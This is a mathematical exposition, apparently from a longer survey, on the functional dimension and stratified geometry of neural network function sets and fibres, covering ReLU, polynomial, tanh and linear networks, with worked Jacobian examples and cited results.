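The values of the neural tangent kernel K on a batch Z form the matrix J_Z J_Zᵀ, which has the same rank as J_Z. The Fisher matrix comes from the product in the other order, J_Zᵀ J_Z. When gradient descent takes a small step on training inputs x₁, …, x_k, the output at any input z changes by a weighted sum of K(z, x₁), …, K(z, x_k).

The batch rank cannot exceed the number of outputs times the number of inputs in the batch. With 1,000 inputs and ten outputs, the rank is at most 10,000, so the weights of a million-weight network can move in at least 990,000 independent directions without changing any output on the batch to first order. Gradient descent on this batch never steps in those directions.

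Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) proved a stronger statement for ReLU networks with one output in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*. Near almost every weight setting, weight space is a product of two smooth pieces. Moving along the first piece changes the outputs on the batch, while moving along the second leaves them unchanged. The batch functional dimension is the dimension of the first piece, and they describe it as the local number of effective trainable parameters for that batch.

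### A network with seven weights

The seven-weight ReLU network of the previous section has the architecture (1, 2, 1), meaning one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It computes

f(x) = max(0, a₁·max(0, b₁x + c₁) + a₂·max(0, b₂x + c₂) + e).

The signs of the seven weights divide weight space into 128 regions of equal shape, and Grigsby and colleagues compare two of them.

In the first region, c₂ is negative and the other six weights are positive. In terms of the weights, the five numbers that determine the function are:

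- the height of the flat piece, e
- the position of the first bend, −c₁/b₁
- the position of the second bend, −c₂/b₂
- the slope between the bends, a₁b₁
- the slope after the second bend, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

In the second region, a₂ and b₂ are positive and the other five weights are negative. Only two numbers determine the function:

- the position of the bend, −(a₂c₂ + e)/(a₂b₂)
- the slope after it, a₂b₂.

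The Jacobian confirms both counts. For the first region, take c₂ = −1 and set the other weights to 1, which puts the bends at −1 and 1. Five inputs give these rows:

| Input x | a₁ | b₁ | c₁ | a₂ | b₂ | c₂ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

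The rows are independent, so the rank is at least 5. The two rescalings rule out anything higher.

The rank depends on which inputs are chosen. On each straight piece of the function, the rows depend linearly on x, so a third input on the same piece does not raise the rank. Five inputs that are all greater than 1 would give rank 2. Grigsby and colleagues show that for a network with n₀ input coordinates, n₀ + 1 well-placed inputs in every linear region are enough, provided the weights are typical and a small change to them does not alter how the regions fit together.

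For the second region, set a₂ = b₂ = 1 and the other weights to −1. The rows are zero for x < 2, and for x > 2 they are

(0, 0, 0, x − 1, x, 1, 1).

Two different inputs greater than 2 give rank 2, and no further input raises it.

The regions differ because of the output neuron. In the first region it is on for every input, so the function has both of the hidden layer's bends. At the weights chosen in the second region, it is off for all x < 2, so the function loses the hidden layer's bends at −1 and 1 and has only the bend created by the output neuron.

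Even the first region falls short of what three straight pieces could do. A continuous function with three pieces has six degrees of freedom, a slope and a height for each. Here the left piece has to be flat, which removes one. If the hidden neurons face in opposite directions, the constraint takes another form. Grigsby and colleagues give the example

max(0, max(0, 2x − 5) + max(0, −x + 4) + 1),

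with slopes −1, 1 and 2. The middle slope is always the sum of the outer two, so the functional dimension is again 5.

Two weight settings can also have different functional dimensions when they give the same function. Both of these networks compute max(0, x + 1):

max(0, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 1),

max(0, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 2)).

With the first set of weights, each hidden neuron produces one part of the rising line, so a small change to the weights can tilt the two parts separately, and the functional dimension is at least 4. With the second set, one hidden neuron produces the whole line and the output neuron hides the effect of the other, so the functional dimension is 2. Functional dimension therefore depends on the weights and cannot be determined from the function alone.

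### Why smooth activations behave differently

A matrix has rank at least r if it has an r × r submatrix with non-zero determinant. If the activation is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, as for tanh and polynomials, then each such determinant is an analytic function of the weights. An analytic function on ℝᴺ that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the rank reaches r at a single weight setting, it is at least r at almost all of them, and the critical parameters of such a network therefore have measure zero.

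For ReLU networks, each determinant is a polynomial only within a region of weight space where no neuron switches on or off at the chosen inputs. It can be zero throughout one region and non-zero in the next. In the example above, every 3×3 determinant is zero throughout the second region, which takes up 1/128 of weight space if all signs are equally likely.

This contrast is less sharp in practice than in theory. The softplus function log(1 + e^{βz})/β is analytic and approaches ReLU as β grows. Replacing every ReLU in the example with a softplus would make the rank the same in both regions, apart from a set of measure zero. But at β = 10, a neuron with input −2 has a slope of about 2·10⁻⁹, so moving in some of the directions that count fully towards the rank would barely change the function.

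### Formulas for the largest dimension

For a ReLU network with layer widths n₀, n₁, …, n_m, each hidden neuron has one rescaling. Grigsby and colleagues deduced that the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron also has exactly one bias, so this bound equals the number of connections between neurons plus the number of output biases:

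n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + … + n_{m−1}n_m + n_m.

For widths (1, 2, 1), the bound is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. For widths (784, 100, 100, 10), a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the bound is 89,410, compared with 89,610 weights and biases.

Grigsby and colleagues proved in 2022 that this upper bound on the dimension is exact if every layer is narrower than the one before. Their proof adds layers at the input end. A new first layer with n₀ inputs and n₁ neurons has n₁ switching hyperplanes, and each hyperplane in n₀-dimensional space has n₀ degrees of freedom. If every hyperplane produces a bend in the output, the function determines them all, so the layer contributes n₀n₁ dimensions. Because the new layer has fewer neurons than inputs, it can produce every combination of zero or positive values. These are the only values the later layers can receive from it, so they lose none of their own dimensions.

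In 2026, Grillo and Montúfar settled nearly all the other cases by proving that the bound is exact whenever the input layer and all hidden layers have width at least two. This follows from their open set of identifiable weights, described in the previous section. Each fibre there contains only reordered and rescaled copies of one setting of the weights, so its dimension is the number of hidden neurons. The theorem does not cover (1, 2, 1), which has a single input, but the calculation above shows that this architecture also reaches the bound.

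Networks with monomial activations σ(z) = zʳ also have one rescaling per hidden neuron. If r is large enough for the uniqueness theorem of Finkel and colleagues, the dimension is again the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. For lower r, the number of coefficients in the polynomials that the network computes can also limit the dimension. With two inputs, one output, no biases and r = 3, n hidden neurons have 3n weights and n rescalings, so the expected dimension is 2n. But a cubic form in two variables has only four coefficients, and two neurons already give four dimensions, so a third adds none.

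A network whose activation is a generic polynomial of high degree has no rescaling symmetry, and its function set has as many dimensions as the network has weights. For example, a single neuron aσ(bx) with σ(z) = z² outputs ab²x², which determines only the product ab². With σ(z) = z + z², the output is abx + ab²x², so the ratio of the two coefficients gives b, and either coefficient then gives a. The residual networks of the previous section, with one weight matrix per block, also have finite generic fibres, so the dimension of their function set equals the number of weights.

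### Architectures that fall short

The *expected dimension* of a polynomial network is the smaller of two upper bounds: the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, and the number of available coefficients. An architecture is *defective* if its true dimension is lower, and the difference is its *defect*.

Some defects come from an additional continuous symmetry. Consider n squaring neurons, d inputs and one output, with n at most d. The network computes

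a₁(b₁·x)² + … + aₙ(bₙ·x)²,

which is a quadratic form of rank at most n. Besides rescaling, the fibre contains the rotations that mix squares, and these form a family of dimension n(n − 1)/2. The dimension is therefore nd − n(n − 1)/2. Three neurons with ten inputs give 27 rather than 30.

Other defects have a less obvious cause. A network with three inputs, five neurons with σ(z) = z⁴ and one output has a function set of dimension 14, one less than expected. Subtracting the five rescalings from the 20 weights gives an upper bound of 15, and forms of degree four in three variables have 15 coefficients, which gives the same bound. If the dimension were 15, the network would reach an open set of all such forms.

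To see why, let b₁, …, b₅ be the incoming weight vectors. A quadratic form q in three variables has six coefficients, and requiring it to vanish at five given vectors imposes five linear equations, so a non-zero q with q(b₁) = … = q(b₅) = 0 always exists. Now turn q² into a differential operator by replacing each variable with the corresponding partial derivative. Applied to a(b·x)⁴, this operator gives the number

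24·a·q(b)².

This number is zero at b = bᵢ, and so are its first derivatives with respect to a and b, because q(b) appears squared. The operator therefore sends every first-order change of the function to zero. This gives one linear equation that all such changes satisfy, so the Jacobian rank cannot exceed 14.

Grillo and Montúfar point out that a 1995 theorem of Alexander and Hirschowitz gives the dimensions of shallow polynomial networks. For monomial activations of degree three or more, with one output and no biases, the dimension is lower than expected in only four cases, each time by one: degree 4 with 3 inputs and 5 neurons, 4 inputs and 9 neurons, or 5 inputs and 14 neurons, and degree 3 with 5 inputs and 7 neurons. Such defects are therefore rare in shallow networks of this kind, except those with squaring neurons.

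The known defects of ReLU networks come from layers of width one. Grigsby and colleagues studied chains (1, 1, …, 1), in which every layer has a single neuron. The first neuron produces a function with one bend. Later neurons can cut off part of the graph, flip it or rescale it, but the result is always constant, flat on one side of a single bend, or a ramp between two flat pieces. Four numbers determine a ramp: two bend positions and two heights. The chains (1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have dimensions 2, 3 and 4, as the bound predicts, and every longer chain has dimension 4.

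Adding inputs does not remove the defect. For widths (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) the bound is 6, but the function is a ramp along some direction in the input plane. Specifying that direction takes one number in addition to the four that describe a ramp with one input, so the dimension is 5.

| Network | Expected dimension or bound | Actual dimension | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, widths (10, 5, 10), no biases | 95 | 75 | 20 |
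| squaring, widths (10, 3, 1), no biases | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| fourth powers, widths (3, 5, 1), no biases | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| ReLU, chain of 5 ones | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ReLU, chain of 100 ones | 100 | 4 | 96 |

Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that every architecture has some weight setting whose fibre is finite up to reordering and rescaling. They note that if this finiteness held on an open set of weights, architectures with layers of width one would also reach the full dimension. That stronger version is false for chains of five or more ones, because their dimension stays at 4.

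The usual first step in finding a defect is to compute the Jacobian at random weights and inputs and compare its rank with the expected dimension. For an analytic activation, a single random draw gives the largest rank with probability one, provided there are enough inputs. Exact arithmetic avoids having to decide whether a tiny number is really zero.

Full rank at a single weight setting proves that an architecture is not defective. A low rank suggests a defect, but proving one requires an argument that holds for all weights, such as those above using rotations or the quadratic form. For ReLU networks, a low rank at random weights is even weaker evidence, because the largest rank may occur only in a region that random draws rarely reach.

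### What dimension says about capacity

The *covering number* of a set of functions at tolerance ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the set is within ε of one of them. The covering number is about 1/ε for a line segment, 1/ε² for a square, and C/εᵈ for a bounded piece of a smooth d-dimensional set, where C is some constant.

Covering numbers lead to bounds on how much data a network needs. Suppose there are M candidate functions, and the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. With k independent examples, the average error on the data and the true average error differ by at most about

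√(ln M / 2k)

for all M functions at once, with high probability. If M = C/εᵈ, then ln M is d·ln(1/ε) + ln C. The number of examples that this argument requires grows in proportion to d, the dimension of the function set, which may be well below the number of weights.

This correction is small for typical networks. It removes 200 of the 89,610 dimensions of the digit network above. With ε = 0.01 and C = 1, the bound would still require about 20 million examples to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, although networks of this size learn to recognise digits from tens of thousands. The bound is weak because it has to hold for every function in the set, including those that training would never reach.

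The constant C can matter as much as the dimension. For example, a curve can run back and forth across a unit square in 100 parallel lines, 0.01 apart. The curve is one-dimensional, but at tolerance 0.1 it takes about as many points to cover as the whole square. Its covering number grows like that of a curve only at tolerances well below 0.01.

The function sin(wx), with a single weight w, is a more extreme case. For any n, there are n inputs on which varying w produces every pattern of positive and negative outputs. The *pseudodimension* of a family of functions is the largest number of inputs, each with its own threshold, for which the family can produce every pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds. The pseudodimension of sin(wx) is therefore infinite, although its functional dimension is at most 1.

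Grigsby and Lindsey therefore use a local version, the *persistent pseudodimension* of a weight setting. Roughly, it is the largest number of inputs for which arbitrarily small weight changes can produce every pattern of increases and decreases, with the network's current outputs as the thresholds. For sin(wx) this number is 1 at typical w. Small changes in w move the outputs at two inputs always in the same direction or always in opposite directions, so they cannot produce all four patterns.

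For almost all weights of a ReLU network with one output, the functional dimension is provably a lower bound on the persistent pseudodimension. The idea is that if the Jacobian with respect to the weights has rank k on k inputs, small weight changes can raise or lower each of the k outputs independently, and so produce every pattern of increases and decreases.

In other families, curvature can make the two numbers differ at special weights. Suppose that small changes s and t in two weights change three outputs by s, t and s² − t². The rank is 2, but all eight sign patterns occur for arbitrarily small s and t. For example, when s and t are both positive, the third change is positive if s is larger and negative if t is larger. If the starting weights shift slightly, to p and q, the third change becomes roughly 2ps − 2qt, and two of the eight patterns disappear.

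Grigsby and Lindsey's upper bound allows for this. They treat the entries of the Jacobian as polynomials in the weights and count how many rows are linearly independent when the coefficients must be constants. In the example, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2p, −2q). The third is a combination of the other two only if the coefficients can vary with p and q, so this count is 3, although the rank is 2 at every weight setting. Grigsby and Lindsey conjecture that for ReLU networks the persistent pseudodimension equals the functional dimension at almost all weights. They expect it to yield bounds on the difference between training and test error that vary across weight space, but leave this to later work.

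At critical parameters, the rank of the Jacobian can also be lower than the dimension of the set of functions that nearby weights produce. In the four-weight network uvᵀ, the Jacobian has rank 0 at the origin, but weights close to the origin produce a three-dimensional family of matrices.

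## Dividing the function set and the fibres into smooth pieces

The cone of matrices uvᵀ is a smooth three-dimensional manifold except at its tip, which is a manifold of dimension zero. A *stratification* divides a set in this way into disjoint smooth manifolds, called *strata*. Each point must have a neighbourhood that meets only finitely many strata.

### How strata fit together

Useful stratifications also restrict how the strata touch. Write T̄ for the *closure* of a stratum T, which consists of T and all limits of sequences in T. The *frontier condition* requires, for all strata S and T, that

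if S meets T̄, then S ⊆ T̄.

For example, the weights with ab = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin. We could take the whole line b = 0 as one stratum and the line a = 0 without the origin as another. Both are smooth, but the closure of the second contains the origin and no other point of the first, so the frontier condition fails. The condition holds if we make the origin a separate stratum.

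The frontier condition does not guarantee that a set looks alike at all points of a stratum. Mather (1970), in *Notes on Topological Stability*, discusses an example of Hassler Whitney's, the surface

y² = x²(z² − x).

At each height z ≠ 0, the cross-section is a curve that crosses itself at x = y = 0 and forms a loop between x = 0 and x = z². The loop shrinks as z approaches 0, and at z = 0 the curve has a cusp (a sharp point) instead of a crossing. We can divide the surface into two strata, the z-axis and the rest of the surface (a stratum may have several separate parts). The frontier condition holds because every point of the axis is a limit of points on the rest of the surface. But the surface has a different shape near the origin than near any other point of the axis.

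Whitney's two conditions rule this out by comparing directions. Let p₁, p₂, … be points of T that converge to a point q of S, and suppose the tangent spaces of T at these points converge to a limit τ.

- Condition A: τ contains the tangent space of S at q.
- Condition B: if points q₁, q₂, … of S also converge to q, and the lines through pₖ and qₖ converge to a direction ℓ, then τ contains ℓ.

On Whitney's surface, the line through the point (0, 0, z) on the axis and the far end of the loop at the same height, (z², 0, z), always has direction (1, 0, 0). At the far end of the loop the surface has normal vector (1, 0, −2z), so its tangent planes there converge to the plane x = 0 as z approaches 0. That plane contains the z-axis, as condition A requires, but not the direction (1, 0, 0). Condition B fails at the origin, so the origin has to become a stratum of its own.

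A *Whitney stratification* satisfies the frontier condition and condition B. Mather proved that condition B implies condition A. He also proved that, for any two points in the same connected component of a stratum, a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries a neighbourhood of one onto a neighbourhood of the other and preserves all the strata.

This map cannot always be smooth. Goresky (2012), in *Introduction to the Papers of R. Thom and J. Mather*, recalls another example of Whitney's, in which four sheets meet along a line and one of them gradually turns along that line. In a cross-section, the sheets are four lines through a point. The derivative of a smooth map at that point is linear, and a linear map of the plane that keeps three of the lines in place also keeps the fourth, so it cannot take the fourth line to its turned position.

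### Why the sets of a network have stratifications

A *semialgebraic set* is a set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Every semialgebraic set has a finite Whitney stratification. Whitney proved this for sets defined by equations alone, and Łojasiewicz and Thom extended the result to sets defined with inequalities.

The fibres of a polynomial network are semialgebraic because polynomial equations in the weights define them. The function set is also semialgebraic, by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which states that a polynomial map sends semialgebraic sets to semialgebraic sets. The theorem applies because the network's function is a list of coefficients, each of which is a polynomial in the weights. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) uses this argument for a simplified, polynomial version of the attention layers in transformers.

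Inequalities can appear in the function set even if the weights are unrestricted. Consider two inputs x and y, two neurons with σ(z) = z³ and one output. Cube roots absorb the outgoing weights, so the network computes u³ + v³, where u and v are linear in x and y. This factors as

(u + v)(u² − uv + v²).

The second factor is zero only where u and v are both zero. Unless u and v are proportional, the function therefore vanishes on exactly one line through the origin. In fact, the function set consists of the zero function and all cubic forms that vanish on exactly one line. It has three strata:

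- forms that vanish on one line and are not cubes, such as x³ + y³ (dimension 4)
- non-zero cubes of linear forms, such as x³ (dimension 2)
- the zero function (dimension 0).

As the previous section showed, the function set has dimension four, the largest possible for cubic forms in two variables. But it contains none of the forms that vanish on three lines, such as xy(x + y), and these forms fill an open region. No polynomial equation can separate the two regions, because a polynomial that vanishes on a four-dimensional region of ℝ⁴ is zero everywhere.

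For ReLU networks, the usual approach is to fix finitely many inputs and study the list of outputs. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) divides weight space into regions according to which neurons are on for which inputs. Polynomial inequalities describe each region, and within it the outputs are polynomials in the weights. There are finitely many regions, so the possible lists of outputs form a semialgebraic set.

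The pieces for different regions depend on one another because they share weights. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. If both neurons are on, the network multiplies the input by W₂W₁. If only the first is on, it multiplies the input by the first neuron's contribution to W₂W₁. The difference between these matrices is the second neuron's contribution, which has rank at most one, so its determinant is zero. Alexandr and Montúfar also derive equations of this kind for deeper networks.

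Evaluating the functions only on a fixed set of inputs can change the geometry of the function set. A single ReLU neuron without a bias, a·max(0, bx), computes either c·max(0, x) or c·max(0, −x) for some number c, so its function set consists of two lines that cross at the zero function. On the inputs 1 and −1, the outputs are (c, 0) or (0, c), which also form two crossing lines. On the inputs 1 and 2, the outputs are (c, 2c) or (0, 0), which form a single line with no crossing. Fixing the inputs can also create a crossing, because different functions can have the same outputs on those inputs.

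The outputs of a polynomial network on enough inputs determine all the coefficients of its function. With ReLU and biases, no finite batch of inputs is enough to distinguish all functions. If c is larger than every input in the batch, for example, max(0, x − c) is zero on the whole batch and can't be distinguished from the zero function. Alexandr and Montúfar cite an earlier theorem that avoids fixing a batch. It describes the functions of a deep ReLU network as a semialgebraic set within a standard representation of piecewise linear functions.

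Networks built from tanh or the exponential are not semialgebraic, but the theory of *o-minimal structures* covers them. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets that contains the semialgebraic ones and is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. Every subset of the number line in the collection must be a finite union of points and intervals. In 1996 Alex Wilkie proved that there is an o-minimal structure containing the graph of the exponential function. It also contains the graph of tanh, since tanh z = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

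Ta Lê Loi showed that sets in an o-minimal structure also have Whitney stratifications, and *Stratification Theory* (Trotman, 2020) surveys this and related results. The set of outputs a tanh network can produce on a finite batch therefore has a finite Whitney stratification. The argument does not cover sine on the whole real line, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros.

### The 3-2-3 linear network

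A linear network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs can compute every 3×3 matrix of rank at most 2. The matrices of rank 2, 1 and 0 form strata of dimension 8, 5 and 0.

To derive the dimension for m×n matrices of rank r, reorder the rows and columns until the r×r block A in the top left corner is invertible:

M = [A B; C D].

Subtracting multiples of the top rows from the bottom rows removes C and leaves E = D − CA⁻¹B in place of D. This does not change the rank, so

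rank M = r + rank E.

M has rank r exactly if E = 0, that is, if D = CA⁻¹B. We can choose A, B and C freely near their current values, and they determine D smoothly. The matrices of rank r therefore form a smooth manifold of dimension

r² + r(n − r) + (m − r)r = r(m + n − r).

For 3×3 matrices this gives 2·4 = 8 and 1·5 = 5.

The same calculation shows how the strata meet. Near a 3×3 matrix of rank 1, A is a single number, B and C have two entries each, and E is a 2×2 matrix. The function set contains M if E has rank at most 1. Near this matrix, the set therefore looks like the product of a flat five-dimensional space and the cone of 2×2 matrices uvᵀ. Moving in the five flat directions keeps the rank at 1, and moving away from the tip of the cone raises it to 2.

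These strata satisfy the frontier condition because the closure of the set of matrices of rank r consists of all matrices of rank at most r. Condition B follows from symmetry. For semialgebraic strata S and T, it can fail only on a part of S with lower dimension than S. Multiplying on the left and right by suitable invertible matrices takes any matrix of rank r to any other and maps each rank stratum to itself. So if condition B failed at one matrix of rank r, it would fail at all of them, which is impossible because the part where it fails has lower dimension than the stratum.

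### Strata of the fibres of linear networks

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024), in *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, stratify the fibre of a matrix W, which is the set of weight settings whose layer matrices multiply to W. They group these weight settings by the ranks of all products of consecutive layer matrices. For three layers these are the ranks of W₁, W₂, W₃, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and W₃W₂W₁. Each group is a stratum, and they prove that every stratum is a smooth manifold and give its dimension.

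Their smallest example is a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output that computes the zero map. This happens when either the outgoing weight is zero, which leaves a plane of incoming weights, or both incoming weights are zero, which leaves a line of outgoing weights. The strata are the plane without the origin, the line without the origin, and the origin.

With two layers, only the ranks of W₂ and W₁ can vary within a fibre. For the 3-2-3 network, the formula gives these dimensions:

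| Matrix W | Strata (rk W₂, rk W₁) and their dimensions |
|---|---|
| rank 2 | (2, 2): 4 |
| rank 1 | (1, 1): 3; (2, 1): 5; (1, 2): 5 |
| zero | (0, 0): 0; (1, 0): 4; (0, 1): 4; (2, 0): 6; (0, 2): 6; (1, 1): 7 |

The fibre over a matrix of rank 2 is smooth and has four dimensions, one for each entry of the invertible 2 × 2 matrix that mixes the two hidden neurons. According to a formula of Trager and colleagues, the fibre has two connected pieces, because one hidden layer has exactly the width that the rank requires. The mixing matrix has positive determinant in one piece and negative determinant in the other.

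We can check the largest number in the table directly. The matrices W₁ of rank 1 form a set of dimension 1·(2 + 3 − 1) = 4. For W₂W₁ to be zero, W₂ must map to zero the one hidden direction that W₁ reaches. This leaves three free numbers in W₂, its values on the remaining hidden direction, so the total dimension is 4 + 3 = 7.

The fibre over a matrix of rank 1 resembles a fibre of a smaller network. Its strata have dimensions 3, 5 and 5, each three more than the dimension of the corresponding stratum over the zero matrix in the network uvᵀ, where the strata are the origin and two punctured planes. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) proves more generally that subtracting r from the width of every layer turns a question about products of rank r into one about the zero matrix, without changing the number of irreducible components or their codimension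 in the weight space. Subtracting 1 from the widths 3, 2 and 3 gives 2, 1 and 2, the widths of uvᵀ.

We can tell which strata touch by comparing their ranks. *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* (Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, 2026) proves that one stratum lies in the closure of another if and only if none of its ranks is higher than the corresponding rank of the other. The "only if" direction is easy, because a small enough change in the weights can raise the rank of a matrix but cannot lower it, while the "if" direction is much harder to prove.

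In the fibre over the zero matrix, stratum (1, 0) therefore lies in the closure of both (2, 0) and (1, 1). But (2, 0) does not lie in the closure of (1, 1), even though (2, 0) has the smaller dimension. Three strata in this fibre, of dimensions 6, 7 and 6, lie in no other stratum's closure.

Larger networks have many more strata. With four inputs, six hidden neurons and five outputs, the fibre over a matrix of rank 1 has 17 strata, with dimensions from 11 to 35. The typical fibre of this network has dimension 54 − 20 = 34.

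### Moving between strata

Shewchuk and Bhattacharya describe how to move from a stratum to those above it by tracking how far information travels through the network. They represent each independent direction by an interval from the layer where it first appears to the last layer it reaches. Layer 0 is the input, layer 1 the hidden layer and layer 2 the output. If all weights of the 3-2-3 network are zero, no information travels between layers, so there are three intervals [0, 0], two intervals [1, 1] and three intervals [2, 2].

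If we give W₁ a small nonzero entry, one input direction reaches the hidden layer. This joins the intervals [0, 0] and [1, 1] into [0, 1] and moves the weights from stratum (0, 0) to (0, 1). If W₂ then carries the other hidden direction to the output, [1, 1] and [2, 2] join into [1, 2], and the weights move to stratum (1, 1). The network still computes zero, because no interval runs from input to output. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya call such steps *connecting moves*.

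With three layers of weights, a *swapping move* is also possible within a fibre. Take one input, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and one output, with

W₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, W₂ = (0, 1), W₃ = 0.

The input reaches only the first neuron of the first hidden layer, and W₂ uses only the second, so W₂W₁ = 0. Changing W₁ to (1, ε)ᵀ makes W₂W₁ = ε, so the input now reaches the second hidden layer. All three layers keep their ranks, but the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] become [0, 2] and [1, 1]. The network's function does not change, because W₃ is still zero.

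This example also shows why the labels must include the ranks of products. One stratum lies in the closure of another if and only if a sequence of connecting and swapping moves leads from the first to the second.

### Symmetry and rank in shallow nonlinear networks

A natural step for nonlinear networks is to divide weight space by the symmetries that act on it. The *orbit* of a weight setting is the set of all settings we can reach by reordering and rescaling its neurons. The *quotient* is the space with one point for each orbit.

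Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer, one output and activations that permit rescaling, such as ReLU and monomials. For a fixed batch of inputs, they divide weight space into finitely many strata on which the dimension of the orbit and the Jacobian rank are both constant. For a single squaring neuron with two inputs, a(w·x)², the strata are as follows, provided that the batch contains at least three inputs in different directions:

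| Weights | Dimension of stratum | Dimension of orbit | Jacobian rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≠ 0, w ≠ 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 0, w ≠ 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a ≠ 0, w = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top stratum in Dong and Cheng's result consists of weights where the symmetries account for every direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Its quotient by these symmetries is a smooth manifold, on which distinct nearby points give different outputs and the Fisher metric gives every non-zero step a positive length.

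In the example, we can rescale w to length 1, so each point in the top stratum's quotient consists of a direction on the circle and a non-zero number a. The quotient corresponds to the functions only locally, because w and −w give the same function but lie in different orbits under positive rescaling.

The result is narrower than it first appears, because the top stratum can be empty. With m neurons and d-dimensional inputs, this stratum requires a Jacobian of rank md, so it is empty if the batch contains fewer than md inputs. With two or more squaring neurons, it is empty for any batch size. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) notes that quadratic activations always bring additional symmetries, including the rotations described earlier. Yet Dong and Cheng's main worked example uses networks of squaring neurons. The functions in that example correspond to the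 symmetric matrices Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, and obtaining them as a quotient would require a larger symmetry group.

The claim about the whole quotient also assumes that the symmetries act *properly*, which fails near inactive neurons. In the example, the settings with a = 1 and w = (ε, 0) converge to a = 1, w = 0 as ε goes to 0. Rescaling them gives settings with a = ε² and w = (1, 0), which converge to a = 0, w = (1, 0). The two limits lie in different orbits, but those orbits have no disjoint neighbourhoods in the quotient. Dong and Cheng call their proposition a "structural statement rather than a fully explicit classification".

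Measurements at selected weights are consistent with a smooth top stratum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) computes Jacobian ranks for nine fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures, at five calibrated random weight settings each. For all the ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, the rank equals the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings. This test cannot detect reorderings, because they connect distant weight settings and do not affect the local rank.

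### Missing limits and boundaries

A stratification describes the functions that a network can realise, but a sequence of these functions may converge to one that it cannot. The network with two cubing neurons can compute

((x + hy)³ − x³)/(3h) = x²y + hxy² + h²y³/3

for every h ≠ 0. As h approaches 0, this converges to x²y, which vanishes on two lines and so is not in the function set. The outgoing weights are ±1/(3h), about ±33 at h = 0.01, and grow without limit. If we train this network to match x²y, the error can come as close to zero as we like but can never reach it.

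Tanh networks have the same problem. Two neurons can compute (tanh((b + h)x) − tanh(bx))/h, which converges to x/cosh²(bx) as h → 0. Near a complex pole p, this limit grows like 1/(x − p)², but a finite sum of tanh neurons grows at most like 1/(x − p), so no such sum equals the limit.

Closedness is a separate question from smoothness. Linear networks have closed function sets, since a limit of matrices of rank at most r also has rank at most r. Henry and colleagues proved that a single layer of their simplified attention also has a closed function set, under mild conditions on its size. If the function of such a layer converges during training, the layer can realise the limit.

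That set still has a boundary, where it ends even though the polynomial equations it satisfies have further solutions nearby. Henry and colleagues found this boundary, which arises when two matrices in the layer have rank one. The layer then depends on an input vector x through a product (k·x)(v·x), where k comes from the matrix that determines attention and v from the matrix that determines what is passed on. The equations also allow sums of two squares, which do not factor into real linear forms. The two cases meet at the boundary, where k and v are proportional and the product is a constant times a square.

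The cubing network's function set also has boundary points, such as x³. The forms x(x² − εy²), which vanish on three lines for every ε > 0, are outside the set and approach x³ as ε goes to 0.

### From existence to usable strata

The existence theorems do little to help us find the strata of a particular network. *Effective Whitney Stratification of Real Algebraic Varieties* (Helmer, Leykin and Nanda, 2023) gives algorithms that compute Whitney stratifications from equations. In the worst case, the computation required by the underlying methods grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits at n = 10. *Faster computation of Whitney stratifications and their minimization* (2024) improves the algorithms and merges unnecessary strata, but for complex rather than real solutions. For a function set, we would usually have to find the equations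 first, because the architecture gives only a formula in terms of the weights.

Even if we knew the strata of the function set, we would not automatically know the shapes of the fibres. Helmer and colleagues explain that one can stratify a map so that all fibres over a stratum have the same shape, provided that the map is *proper*. For a realisation map, this means that functions in a closed and bounded set can come only from a bounded set of weights. Rescaling violates this condition, since the weights (t, 1/t) have product 1 for arbitrarily large t. A theorem of Robert Hardt still guarantees that the fibres of a polynomial network have only finitely many shapes, up to continuous maps with continuous inverses, but it does not identify those shapes for a given architecture.

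Explicit descriptions of the fibres exist for some small ReLU networks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, covers networks with one hidden layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the fibres over generic functions that require every neuron. A hidden layer that receives only positive values may contain k neurons that switch within this range and others that act as linear neurons. Each of the k neurons can be active on either side of its switching boundary, which gives up to 2ᵏ combinations. Changing the active side alters the function by a linear map, which the linear neurons must compensate for. For each combination S, the weights of the linear neurons must satisfy W₂W₁ = A_S, where A_S is a fixed matrix, and some inequalities. Each piece of the fibre is therefore part of a fibre of a linear network.

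## Where the function set itself is singular

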